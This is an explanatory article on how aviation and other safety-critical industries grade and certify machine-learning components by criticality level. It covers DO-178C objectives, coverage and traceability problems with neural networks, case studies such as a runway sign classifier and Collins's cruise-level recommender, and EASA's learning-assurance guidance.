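# Certifying machine-learning components by criticality level

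## Criticality levels and what learned components change

A criticality level is a grade that engineers give to part of a machine according to how much harm its failure could do. The grade determines how carefully the developer must build the part and how much evidence the developer must give the authority that approves it. Developers check a flight control computer far more than a seat-back screen, even though the two may contain similar chips, because a failure of the computer could bring down the aeroplane. Airliners, cars, railway signals and chemical plants all have scales of criticality levels.

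The criticality scales were developed for parts that people design and write line by line. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, and an algorithm fits a model to them. Regulators and manufacturers are trying to grade these models on the same scales but have found it awkward, for reasons that depend on what each level requires. Civil aviation has the most detailed rules, so its scheme comes first.

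### From harm to level

Aircraft engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which covers functions rather than parts. They list what the aircraft must do (hold its attitude, know its position, warn of a stall), how each function could fail, and what would follow. They treat losing a function and getting a wrong answer from it as separate failures, since a crew may notice the loss but miss the wrong answer. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts the outcomes into five classes of severity, and the worse the class, the rarer the outcome has to be. Industry standards assign each class a development assurance level (DAL), the letter in the last column.

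| Severity | What the failure would do | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
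| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

If all the aeroplanes of one type fly 50 million hours in total, a failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour would occur 0.05 times on average. This is roughly what the FAA means by an event that nobody expects to see in the life of the fleet. Meeting the limit is not enough by itself, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe. The FAA treats the figures as aids to engineering judgement and asks for no calculation for minor conditions.

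In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) worked through a notional assessment for an aircraft that lands itself by camera. They classed a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic (level A) and a wrong latitude as hazardous (level B). They assigned runway detection to a learned model and classed a failure to detect the runway as only major (level C), with a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches. The level is lower because the model never moves the controls, and conventional subsystems limit and monitor its output. A part's level depends on its job in the whole system, not on how opaque it is.

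Architecture can lower the item development assurance level (IDAL) of a single piece of hardware or software. Under ARP4754A, the industry guidance for aircraft systems, if two independent parts would both have to fail before the aeroplane is lost, the designer may develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C.

### The scales of other industries

Air traffic management software has its own assurance scales. DO-278A, the ground counterpart of the airborne software standard, defines assurance levels (AL) from 1 to 6. AL1, AL2 and AL3 correspond to airborne levels A, B and C, and AL5 and AL6 correspond to D and E. AL4 falls between C and D and has no airborne equivalent. The European standard ED-153 uses a separate scale, the SWAL, from 1 (strictest) to 4, so the levels of the two ground standards do not match one to one.

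For road vehicles, ISO 26262 assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) based on three ratings of each hazardous event. Engineers rate how badly it could injure people (severity, S1 to S3), how often a vehicle is in a situation where it matters (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's lookup table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A steering assistant that could swerve a car at motorway speed might score 3 + 4 + 3, which gives ASIL D. If the same swerve could happen only in a situation that most drivers meet a few times a year (E2), the total would be 8, which gives ASIL B.

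IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, starts with how much risk must be removed. Suppose a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The protective function must cut the risk by a factor of 500, which falls in the range of 100 to 1,000 for safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, requires ten times more risk reduction. For functions that work continuously, the standard instead sets bands of dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Railway signalling also uses SILs.

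*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles, but criticality scales rarely convert cleanly into one another. An ASIL takes into account the driver's chance of recovery, a SIL measures a reduction in risk, and a DAL starts from the worst credible effect on the aircraft. The letter grades also run in opposite directions, so D is the strictest grade for cars but nearly the least strict for aircraft.

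### Why software gets work instead of a number

The probabilities in the aircraft table suit parts that wear out, such as relays, pumps and chips. These parts fail at random, and their makers can count the failures. Designers use redundancy to reach very low probabilities. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail within the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰).

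Design errors behave differently. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended, and an error, in development, as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Under these definitions, an error may cause a failure but is not itself one. Software does not wear out, but an error in it produces a wrong answer whenever the triggering inputs arrive. Two identical copies give the same wrong answer together, so the multiplication above no longer applies.

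Developers can find errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible or impractical for a complex one. For example, a function with three 32-bit inputs has 2⁹⁶ possible input combinations, which would take about 2.5 trillion years to test at a billion tests a second. The alternative is development assurance, which the FAA defines as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous those actions must be.

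Level A software, then, is software whose developers did the work required for level A. Nobody has measured its failure rate as one per billion hours. Descriptions of the levels often blur this distinction. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, lists a failure rate beside the number of required objectives for each level, and a newcomer could easily take the rate as a property of the software, when it applies to the failure condition in the aircraft. Whether the required work achieves anything like those rates is a separate statistical dispute.

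*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, spells out the implicit argument in DO-178C, the airborne software standard. The study found that the argument draws a conclusion about safety from premises only about correctness, meaning that the code meets its requirements. The standard helps a team implement requirements correctly even if the requirements are bad, so the inference holds only if a separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements and chosen the right criticality level.

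The other finding is that the committee members who wrote the standard broadly agreed on the need for nearly all of its objectives, but not on the reasons for particular ones. They agreed least on why a given objective starts at one level rather than another. The grading came from experience and negotiation, so anyone who wants to extend it to a new technology has no theory for deciding at which level each objective should start.

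### What each level asks for in DO-178C

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's level. An objective is a result the developer has to show. Umer (2025) points out in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* that developers can choose the method.

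| Level | Objectives | Of which with independence | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C. At level D, the developer writes high-level requirements and shows that the finished program meets them. From level C, the developer must also write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly, and show that the code follows them. Level B adds seven objectives, including showing that the low-level requirements are verifiable and that the high-level ones are compatible with the target computer. Level A adds only two, one for the strictest form of coverage and one for machine code that the compiler inserted and that cannot be traced to the source.

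Levels A, B and C differ mostly in independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work is not the person who wrote it. Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ (Rapita Systems counts 33, 21 and 8 for levels A to C), but the increases are the same, with thirteen more at B than at C and twelve more at A than at B. Holloway and Graydon list the thirteen added at B. Ten concern the accuracy of requirements and algorithms and the compliance of requirements, source code, parameter files and executable code, and three concern coverage.

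Learned components cause the most trouble with coverage. To measure coverage, testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests reach. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the programmer may have added something that nobody asked for.

The coverage measures require different tests for a line of code that sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and is either sinking fast or has its wheels up. Statement coverage, the level C measure, needs one test in which the warning sounds. Decision coverage, required from level B, needs a second test in which it stays silent. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), required at level A, needs evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests provide that evidence here: low and sinking fast (warning), sinking fast but not low (silence),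 low only (silence), and low with wheels up (warning). For each condition, two of these tests differ only in that condition and give opposite results. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) states that decision coverage at level B and MC/DC at level A require independent verification. The objective tables in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) show that statement coverage requires it at levels A and B but not at C.

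### What a learned component is

A learned component contains a model fitted to data and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which multiply the values passing from one unit (a "neuron") to the next. During training, an algorithm uses a set of examples to adjust the parameters until the outputs come close to the right answers. Developers use a second set, the validation set, to choose between designs, and a third, the test set, to measure how well the chosen model performs on new examples.

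The aviation work concentrates on frozen models, whose parameters no longer change after training. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the FAA calls these "learned" as opposed to "learning" systems in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. If a model kept adapting in flight, the evidence its developers had gathered on the ground would no longer apply to it.

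A learned component goes through four stages. In data management, developers gather, label and split the examples. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In verification, they establish whether the trained model meets its requirements. In deployment, they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and install it. Durand and colleagues instead divide the checks by what is being checked: the data sets, the model, and the model as it runs in service.

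All four stages depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. Durand and colleagues require an ODD to list these conditions exhaustively, covering places, weather, times of day and types of runway, and to give the proportion in which each will occur. Conventional software has an operating environment too, but for a learned component the ODD also determines which examples belong in the data, so the component may not learn to handle a condition that the ODD omits.

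### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters that read between 0 and 5, in thousands of feet, and the requirement is to raise an alert when they differ by more than 1. Call the readings x₁ and x₂. A network with two neurons can do this, and so can a different one:

- Network 1: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), score = h₁ + h₂ − 1
- Network 2: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 5), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = 4 − h₁ + 2h₂

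Ordinary code downstream raises the alert when the score is above zero. The last column below gives the scores of a faulty version of network 2, in which training left the final weight at 1 instead of 2.

| Readings | Alert due? | Network 1 | Network 2 | Faulty network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 2 | No | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 and 5 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |

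The same program computes these scores for all three networks. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative; then it combines the neurons' outputs. When the faulty network is tested with readings of 1 and 3, the first neuron's sum is 3, which the program keeps, and the second's is −2, which it replaces with zero. This one test therefore runs every line and takes both branches of the program's only "if". Because that "if" contains a single condition, MC/DC is complete as well. The test passes with a score of 1, and coverage is complete, but the network is missing half of the required function. It never raises an alert when the first altimeter reads high, because its score is then always −1.

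If a programmer had written the function with one "if" for each direction of disagreement, the same test would have left a line unexecuted, and the coverage tool would have reported it.

The effect also occurs in networks of useful size. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which a single random input exercised all of a network's code. A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective and learn almost nothing from it. A similar concern seems to be behind a remark in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that existing standards may not serve the intent of certification even where they apply.

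Traceability fails in a different way. DO-178C expects each requirement to be linked in both directions to the code that implements it, so that reviewers can spot missing and extra functions. In network 1, a generous reviewer could make these links by saying that the first neuron handles "x₁ too high" and the second handles "x₂ too high". Network 2 gives identical scores over the whole permitted range, but those labels don't fit it because its first neuron is active in both cases. Changing that neuron's weight in the score from −1 to −1.5 removes the alerts for both readings of 1 and 3 and readings of 3 and 1. No single weight can be traced to just one half of the requirement. The developer also doesn't choose between the two networks, since training may produce either one or any of infinitely many others.

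The two-altimeter example is small enough that a patient engineer could still work out how network 2 behaves, but that is not realistic with millions of parameters. Durand and colleagues add that, unlike the constants in a conventional flight controller, these parameters do not derive from physics or requirements, so tracing one back would mean tracing the data that shaped it. More broadly, Tambon and colleagues say that a specification used to govern the code and now must also cover the data and the learning process.

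Avionics software already loads tables of numbers that control its behaviour, and DO-178C has objectives for these tables, which it calls parameter data items. Dmitriev and colleagues considered applying these objectives to a neural network's parameters. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from these numbers, which is practical for a small configuration table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network.

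### The gaps on record

In spring 2021 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published a joint review of how far existing aviation standards fit machine learning. It has two numbers, AIR6988 and ER-022, and appeared as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Bezzecchi and colleagues give five concerns that this review and an earlier industry report, AFE 87, both document:

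- The intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written "shall" statements, which upsets the usual descent from system requirements to software requirements.
- Engineers cannot interpret the weights, so they cannot link them to requirements.
- Structural coverage no longer distinguishes good testing from poor testing.
- Unintended behaviour in rare conditions is hard to detect, and acceptable performance on data unlike the training data is hard to demonstrate.
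- Developers train on powerful computers and then run the model on limited avionics hardware, and the move can introduce small discrepancies.

Members of the joint committee have described further difficulties. Safety assessors would need figures for the uncertainty from the data, the training, the model and its implementation together. Pilots, developers and accident investigators need different explanations of the same output. If the data are part of the specification, no one can call a bad data set wrong, because it defines what is correct. The solution is to keep system-level requirements that do not depend on the data, and to check the data against them.

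As Dmitriev and colleagues observe, the joint review does not go through DO-178C objective by objective, so it leaves open how much of the standard still applies. The law itself may need little change. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) anticipates no new regulation for models trained before installation, because the basic requirement that systems safely perform their intended function in all foreseeable conditions already applies to neural networks. However, there are too few accepted ways to show that a network meets this requirement, which is one reason EASA has said it will at first keep learned components out of levels A and B. The shortage is less severe at level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so developers avoid two of the hardest problems on the list.

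## Certifying low-criticality components under existing software rules

Some engineers conclude that manufacturers can install learned components at level D without waiting for a new standard. The committee behind DO-178C took many years to reach consensus, and a committee on machine learning may take as long. The most detailed case comes from Dmitriev and colleagues, who went through DO-178C objective by objective and concluded that a developer can meet every level D objective for a neural network with ordinary methods.

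At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, even for hand-written software. There seems little reason to hold a neural network to a stricter rule if it could do no more harm.

### Treating the network as a design

Dmitriev and colleagues consider only frozen networks that developers have trained on labelled examples. The ordinary code around the network follows DO-178C unchanged. For the network, they propose this sequence:

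1. Systems engineers write down in plain text what the component must do, in which conditions and how well.
2. They train the network and hand it to the software team as a finished design.
3. The software team writes code that carries out the network's arithmetic.
4. Testers check the resulting program against the text from step 1.

Training happens before the software life cycle begins, so DO-178C doesn't govern it. A trained network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, so a programmer can code directly from it, as DO-178C expects of low-level requirements. The team may need to add text, for example to specify a library for matrix operations.

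The idea comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. Control engineers often draw a control law as a block diagram, and a software team then produces code from the diagram. DO-331 allows systems engineers to supply the diagram. In that case, the text they worked from counts as both system requirements and high-level software requirements.

If the network is a set of low-level requirements, level D has no objectives for it. Level D has 26 objectives, of which 13 concern development and verification. Dmitriev and colleagues address those 13 as follows.

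| Level D objective | How the workflow deals with it |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Engineers write them as text |
| Requirements that the developer adds go to the safety assessment | Same treatment as other text requirements |
| The software has an architecture | The network is a single block, with normal design around it |
| The team builds the program and loads it on the target computer | No change |
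| High-level requirements comply with system requirements, and trace to them (two objectives) | One text serves as both |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Review |
| The program meets its high-level requirements, and copes with abnormal inputs (two objectives) | Tests that follow from the requirements |
| The program is compatible with the target computer | Tests on that computer |
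| Tests cover all high-level requirements | Review of the tests against the text |
| Barriers between software of different levels hold | Not applicable, since everything is level D |
| Parameter data files are correct and complete | Not applicable, since the weights are part of the design |

The other 13 objectives cover planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. According to the paper, these hardly depend on the technology at any criticality level, although very large data sets may need special care.

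Level D therefore doesn't require traceability of the weights and the source code, or structural coverage. Similarly, if a developer builds the network into a programmable chip, level D requires neither traceability of detailed requirements nor coverage of the code that describes the circuit. Existing guidance on graphics processors covers only cockpit displays, but it adds no objectives at level D, so the paper proposes treating such a processor like any other off-the-shelf chip. It acknowledges that chips with many cores are a separate certification problem.

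This is an analysis of what the standard's text permits, and no authority had to agree with it. None of the 13 objectives mentions training data, so if a developer trains a network on a poor data set, only the tests of the finished program can reveal the problem.

Under DO-178C, testers usually divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test typical and boundary values from each. This would work for the two-altimeter alert, because a tester would try both directions of disagreement and the faulty network would fail. It works less well for a camera, because a network that reads one sign in fog correctly may misread the next, even if a tester puts both in the same class. Dmitriev and colleagues don't say how many foggy images would be enough.

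### Taking a runway sign reader from level D to level C

The same three authors and two colleagues tried to apply the approach one criticality level higher in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their system uses a forward-facing camera to find and read airport signs, and its criticality level depends on how the aircraft uses the result.

- An advisory version shows the sign to a pilot, who still has to watch the surroundings. Its failures would be minor, so it gets level D.
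- A safety monitor warns the crew or brakes in a dangerous situation, such as when the aircraft crosses a holding position without the controller's approval. It gets level C.
- An autonomous version helps the aircraft taxi by itself. It gets level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

The group turned its existing advisory version into the safety monitor. Level C adds 36 objectives to those of level D. The study examines 20 of them, along with three objectives on simulation from DO-331. It leaves out the rest, which concern source code and supporting processes, because the group sees no special difficulty in meeting them for networks.

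| Outcome in the study | Objectives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Peer review of requirements, networks and test procedures, and tests of the networks on images |
| Met for the model only | 4 | Tests of the trained networks in place of tests of the installed program |
| Justified by architecture | 5 | Two different networks and a monitor that compares them |

The last row lists the objectives that the group did not have to meet at level D. At level C, a developer has to identify any low-level requirements that go beyond the high-level ones, trace the low-level requirements to the high-level ones, cover the low-level requirements with tests, and reach statement coverage. The group meets none of these four objectives for the networks themselves, but argues that the second network and the monitor make up for the missing evidence. The fifth objective concerns how software components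 exchange data and trigger one another. The detailed analysis refers to conventional methods for this objective, but the group did not apply them.

The team kept its original network, YOLOv2, a fast 19-layer network that finds and classifies signs in a single pass. It added a second, Faster R-CNN, which uses a 50-layer network to propose places where a sign might be and then examines them. Different people built the two networks in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators (FlightGear and X-Plane). The requirements also specify different hardware, but the study tested the models without installing them on a target computer.

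The monitor releases the first network's answer only if the second network identifies the same sign and draws a box around it in roughly the same place. It measures how well the boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The average on the test images was 0.66, and the team set the minimum at 0.32. Two boxes of equal size reach that minimum when they share slightly less than half their area.

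The team picked 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and the curve that it fitted to the test results puts about 2% of pairs below this value. (The study gives the standard deviation as 0.54, which must be a slip, because values between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much. The fitted curve implies about 0.15.)

A threshold chosen for availability does not establish how often both networks make the same mistake. The study does not report that rate, although its argument for level C depends on it. Each network alone reaches only level D, and the argument for the pair assumes that a shared mistake is unlikely. Combining components to reach a higher level in this way is still disputed for learned components. The second network achieved 100% average precision on its test images, but all of them came from a simulator. Glare or dirt on the lens that neither simulator reproduces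 could mislead both networks at once.

The most reusable part of the study is probably its treatment of data. The team regards the data set as a form of high-level requirement because it defines what the network will do, and they therefore gave it requirements of its own. The images had to come from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), in four kinds of weather and at four times of day. They also had to cover three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. The team tagged every image with its conditions, then used a tool to link the tags to the requirements and count the images for each requirement. They tracked the image files with an extension to ordinary version control.

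Such a check can reveal missing tags, but not missing combinations of conditions. The tool listed 552 images, including 228 in fair weather and 48 in snow. The four weather counts add up to only 480, so 72 images apparently had no weather tag, an omission a reviewer can follow up. However, the requirements list each condition separately. The conditions allow 1,296 combinations, more than twice the number of images, so the team could satisfy every requirement without, for example, any image of a San Diego sign at dawn in fog.

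The exercise also gives some support for keeping the old standards. When the team compared its objectives with EASA's guidance for machine learning, some had no counterpart there, including the check that the test procedures are correct. The team suggests that this may be a gap in the newer guidance.

### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, took a learned component to the FAA. The component is used in the company's Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function, which suggests an altitude to the crew. An airliner's most efficient altitude changes as it burns fuel and becomes lighter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues (one of the three authors is employed at Collins), a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation.

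Collins deliberately chose a low-criticality function. The network only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them, so the function received level D. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a business aviation convention that RCL offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

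The FAA deals with novel questions of this kind through issue papers. An issue paper records a certification question that existing guidance does not settle, and how the FAA and the applicant will resolve it for a particular project. Collins began with a white paper that covered:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the data sets, how the company collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices
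- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of the advisory function

The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, or how this evidence would satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The approved issue paper, special project number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements just because the network was one part of a larger program.

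Bezzecchi and colleagues see RCL as a demonstration that existing processes can certify machine learning. RCL supports a weaker claim than the one Dmitriev and colleagues make. The FAA kept its certification process, but the agreed method uses descriptions of the training data and training procedure, which no level D objective mentions. This suggests that the existing process could accept new kinds of evidence, rather than that the existing objectives were enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no figures for the network's size, its errors or the amount of data, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the agreement was.

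RCL is also unusually convenient to test because its network replaces an existing algorithm. Its developers can presumably run that algorithm on any input and compare the two answers. A network that reads runway signs can't be checked this way, because people train such networks for lack of an algorithm that gives the right answer for every photograph of a sign.

### What authorities have approved by December 2026

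An issue paper settles how an applicant will show compliance. The applicant still has to produce the evidence, and the FAA still has to approve the equipment and its installation in an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agreement on RCL but no approval of equipment containing it, and there is no public sign of one as of December 2026.

For some time, another product, PilotEye, looked likely to be first. It is a camera system that warns the pilot of a light aircraft about nearby traffic. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* describes a neural network that picks out hazards "from birds to helicopters". The Swiss company Daedalean developed PilotEye with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early in 2025, according to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification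 For Cockpit Use*.

Like Collins, Daedalean had only reached agreement on a method. Daedalean's published timeline lists an FAA issue paper and its European equivalent, a certification review item, as finished, and the certification of a specific application as still to come. At the 2025 Paris Airshow, Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri, a journalist at *Vertical*, that the company had worked out a certification method with both EASA and the FAA.

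In August 2025 the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million and planned to prioritize uncrewed aircraft, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). The sale closed in December. ASDNews (2025) reported that civil work would continue but that work on military uses, such as navigation without satellite signals, would speed up. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, September 2026) still included PilotEye among the systems on their way to light aircraft. There is no public record that any authority has certified it.

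The European record is similar. EASA can approve early applications under special conditions before its general rules are ready. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied and that the first formal approvals should come by the end of 2025, but none has been publicly announced. The general rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to them by September.

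As far as public records show, no authority has yet certified a learned component for use in a civil aircraft cockpit. A manufacturer could have obtained an approval quietly, though the first to succeed would have good reason to advertise it. The claim that existing rules suffice therefore rests on one analysis on paper, research prototypes and a few agreements about method. The delays don't show that the method fails at level D, since business decisions may explain some of them.

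### What a level D approval would prove about higher levels

The FAA plans to begin with low-criticality functions and expand as confidence grows. Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years, defended this approach at the same convention as Ford. Evans reports him saying that glass cockpits, fly-by-wire controls and satellite navigation all faced uncertainty until someone certified the first version. Some of what people learn at level D would certainly carry over to higher levels, because developers at every level have to define an operational design domain, control their data and move a model onto avionics hardware, and FAA staff have to learn how to review this work.

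Much less of the evidence carries over to higher levels. A level D approval can't show how to trace a network's low-level requirements or measure the coverage of its tests, because level D requires neither. The runway sign study had this problem at level C and worked around it by adding a second network.

Service experience would not fill the gap quickly. Suppose a level D function flew for 100,000 hours and gave 50 wrong answers. That is one error per 2,000 hours, which is within the limit of one per 1,000 hours for a minor failure condition, but 50 times the limit for a major condition and 5,000 times the limit for a hazardous one. With RCL, the errors would also be hard to count, because a crew that accepts a slightly inefficient altitude burns some extra fuel and may never learn of the error.

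Engineers close to these projects seem aware of the limits. Darren Cofer of Collins, one of the three authors who present RCL as a success, listed the open problems in slides for a 2023 talk. Cofer (2023) calls traceability objectives irrelevant to networks and asks how a developer can show that training introduced no unintended behaviour. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning goes further and states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

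People aiming for level A have started to look beyond DO-178C's objectives. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), prepared by GE Aerospace researchers, uses Overarching Properties, a small set of general claims that a developer can argue for in place of detailed objectives. The runway sign group, which has gone further than anyone else in applying DO-178C to a network, intends to work on the autonomous version next. It plans to study statistical measures of data quality, the stability and robustness of models, and ways to detect inputs unlike the training data. None of these topics is among the DO-178C objectives the group has worked through so far.

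## Learning objectives that grow with criticality

The runway sign group left data quality, robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs for later work. All three appear in the guidance that EASA is preparing for learned components. EASA thinks these components need their own objectives, which should become stricter as criticality rises. The joint committee of SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114) that published the 2021 gap analysis agrees. It is writing a standard to close the gaps, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

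The faulty two-altimeter network is a good argument for new objectives. A reviewer could have checked whether its training data included enough cases in which the first altimeter read high. No objective in DO-178C calls for this check, which matters much more for a camera because nobody can test every input.

### What learning assurance adds

EASA published its objectives in March 2024, in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing the terms of a certification project. Its central idea is learning assurance, which EASA defines as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The actions must also give adequate confidence that the resulting component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", with sufficient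 generalisation (doing well on new data) and robustness (continuing to do well when inputs are disturbed or conditions are poor).

Most of this definition comes from development assurance. EASA keeps the usual requirements-first method for the system as a whole and proposes new methods only for the layers of the design that come from training.

The wording on performance changes what it means to meet a requirement. The landing system that Durand and colleagues imagined had a target of one failed runway detection in 10,000 approaches. A network that fails once in 20,000 approaches meets the requirement, although it will still miss some runways. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft of the joint standard, equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. It also treats a deployed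 model as ordinary software, which is either correct or not. The two positions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model's error rate is below the threshold. The safety assessment then has to show that the aircraft can tolerate the remaining errors.

### A layer between system and item

Among existing aviation standards, ARP4754A covers systems, while DO-178C and its hardware counterpart DO-254 cover items, which are single pieces of software or hardware. A learned component fits neither category well. Suppose a runway detector sharpens the camera image on one processor, runs a neural network on another, and filters the network's outputs in a third program. The requirement to find the runway in rain applies to all three together. Testing the network alone would not show whether the detector meets that requirement, because the sharpening changes the images the network receives.

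EASA therefore adds a middle layer, the AI/ML constituent, which is a group of items that together support one function of a subsystem. At least one item contains a model, and the others prepare the model's inputs or process its outputs. Items without a model stay under the existing standards.

The committee's version, the machine learning constituent, is slightly broader. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, which developers treat as one entity for assurance. It can contain several items, as in EASA's scheme, or form part of a single item. A small network inside a larger program, such as the one Collins built to recommend cruising altitudes, seems to fit the second description. In both cases, engineers move from the ordinary system process to the learning process when they reach the constituent.

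The extra layer also gives "operational design domain" a narrower meaning than it has in other industries. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that car makers use the term for the conditions in which the whole system works. EASA calls those conditions the operational domain and reserves "operational design domain" for the constituent. The constituent's domain needs finer detail, including the range and distribution of each parameter, because developers use it to decide what data to collect. For the runway detector, the operational domain might include daylight landings in rain, and the constituent's domain would add details such as image brightness, the runway's apparent size and the amount of water on the lens.

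### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design and code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and the committee draw the development of a learned component as a W, or two Vs side by side. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running networks, assigns design and validation to the first V, and implementation and verification on the target hardware to the second.

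EASA's objectives run through the W in roughly this order:

1. Engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the constituent, including safety and security. They define the operational design domain, specify what the data must be like and sketch the architecture.
2. They collect, label and prepare data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a type of model and a training method, set the performance that the model has to reach, and train it.
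4. They check the trained model's performance, stability and robustness, and test it against its requirements. This completes the first V.
5. They write a description of the trained model, which becomes the specification for the version that will run in service. They convert the model and build it into software or hardware under the usual standards.
6. They repeat the main tests on the inference model, which is the converted version, and check that the conversion has not damaged anything that they established in step 4.
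7. They integrate the inference model into the constituent and verify the constituent against the requirements from step 1.

The middle peak of the W, at step 4, helps developers find the source of a fault. If the installed detector misses runways that the trained model found, the conversion caused the fault. If both miss the same runways, the fault is in the data, the training or the requirements. A single round of tests at the end would reveal the missed runways but not the cause.

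The W also shows how much EASA's approach differs from that of Dmitriev and colleagues. In their workflow, DO-178C applies to the component's requirements and to everything from about step 5 onwards. EASA adds objectives for steps 2 to 4, where the network acquires its behaviour. Going by the numbering in Issue 02, eight objectives concern data management, sixteen concern learning, and twelve concern implementation.

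### Grading by criticality and by authority

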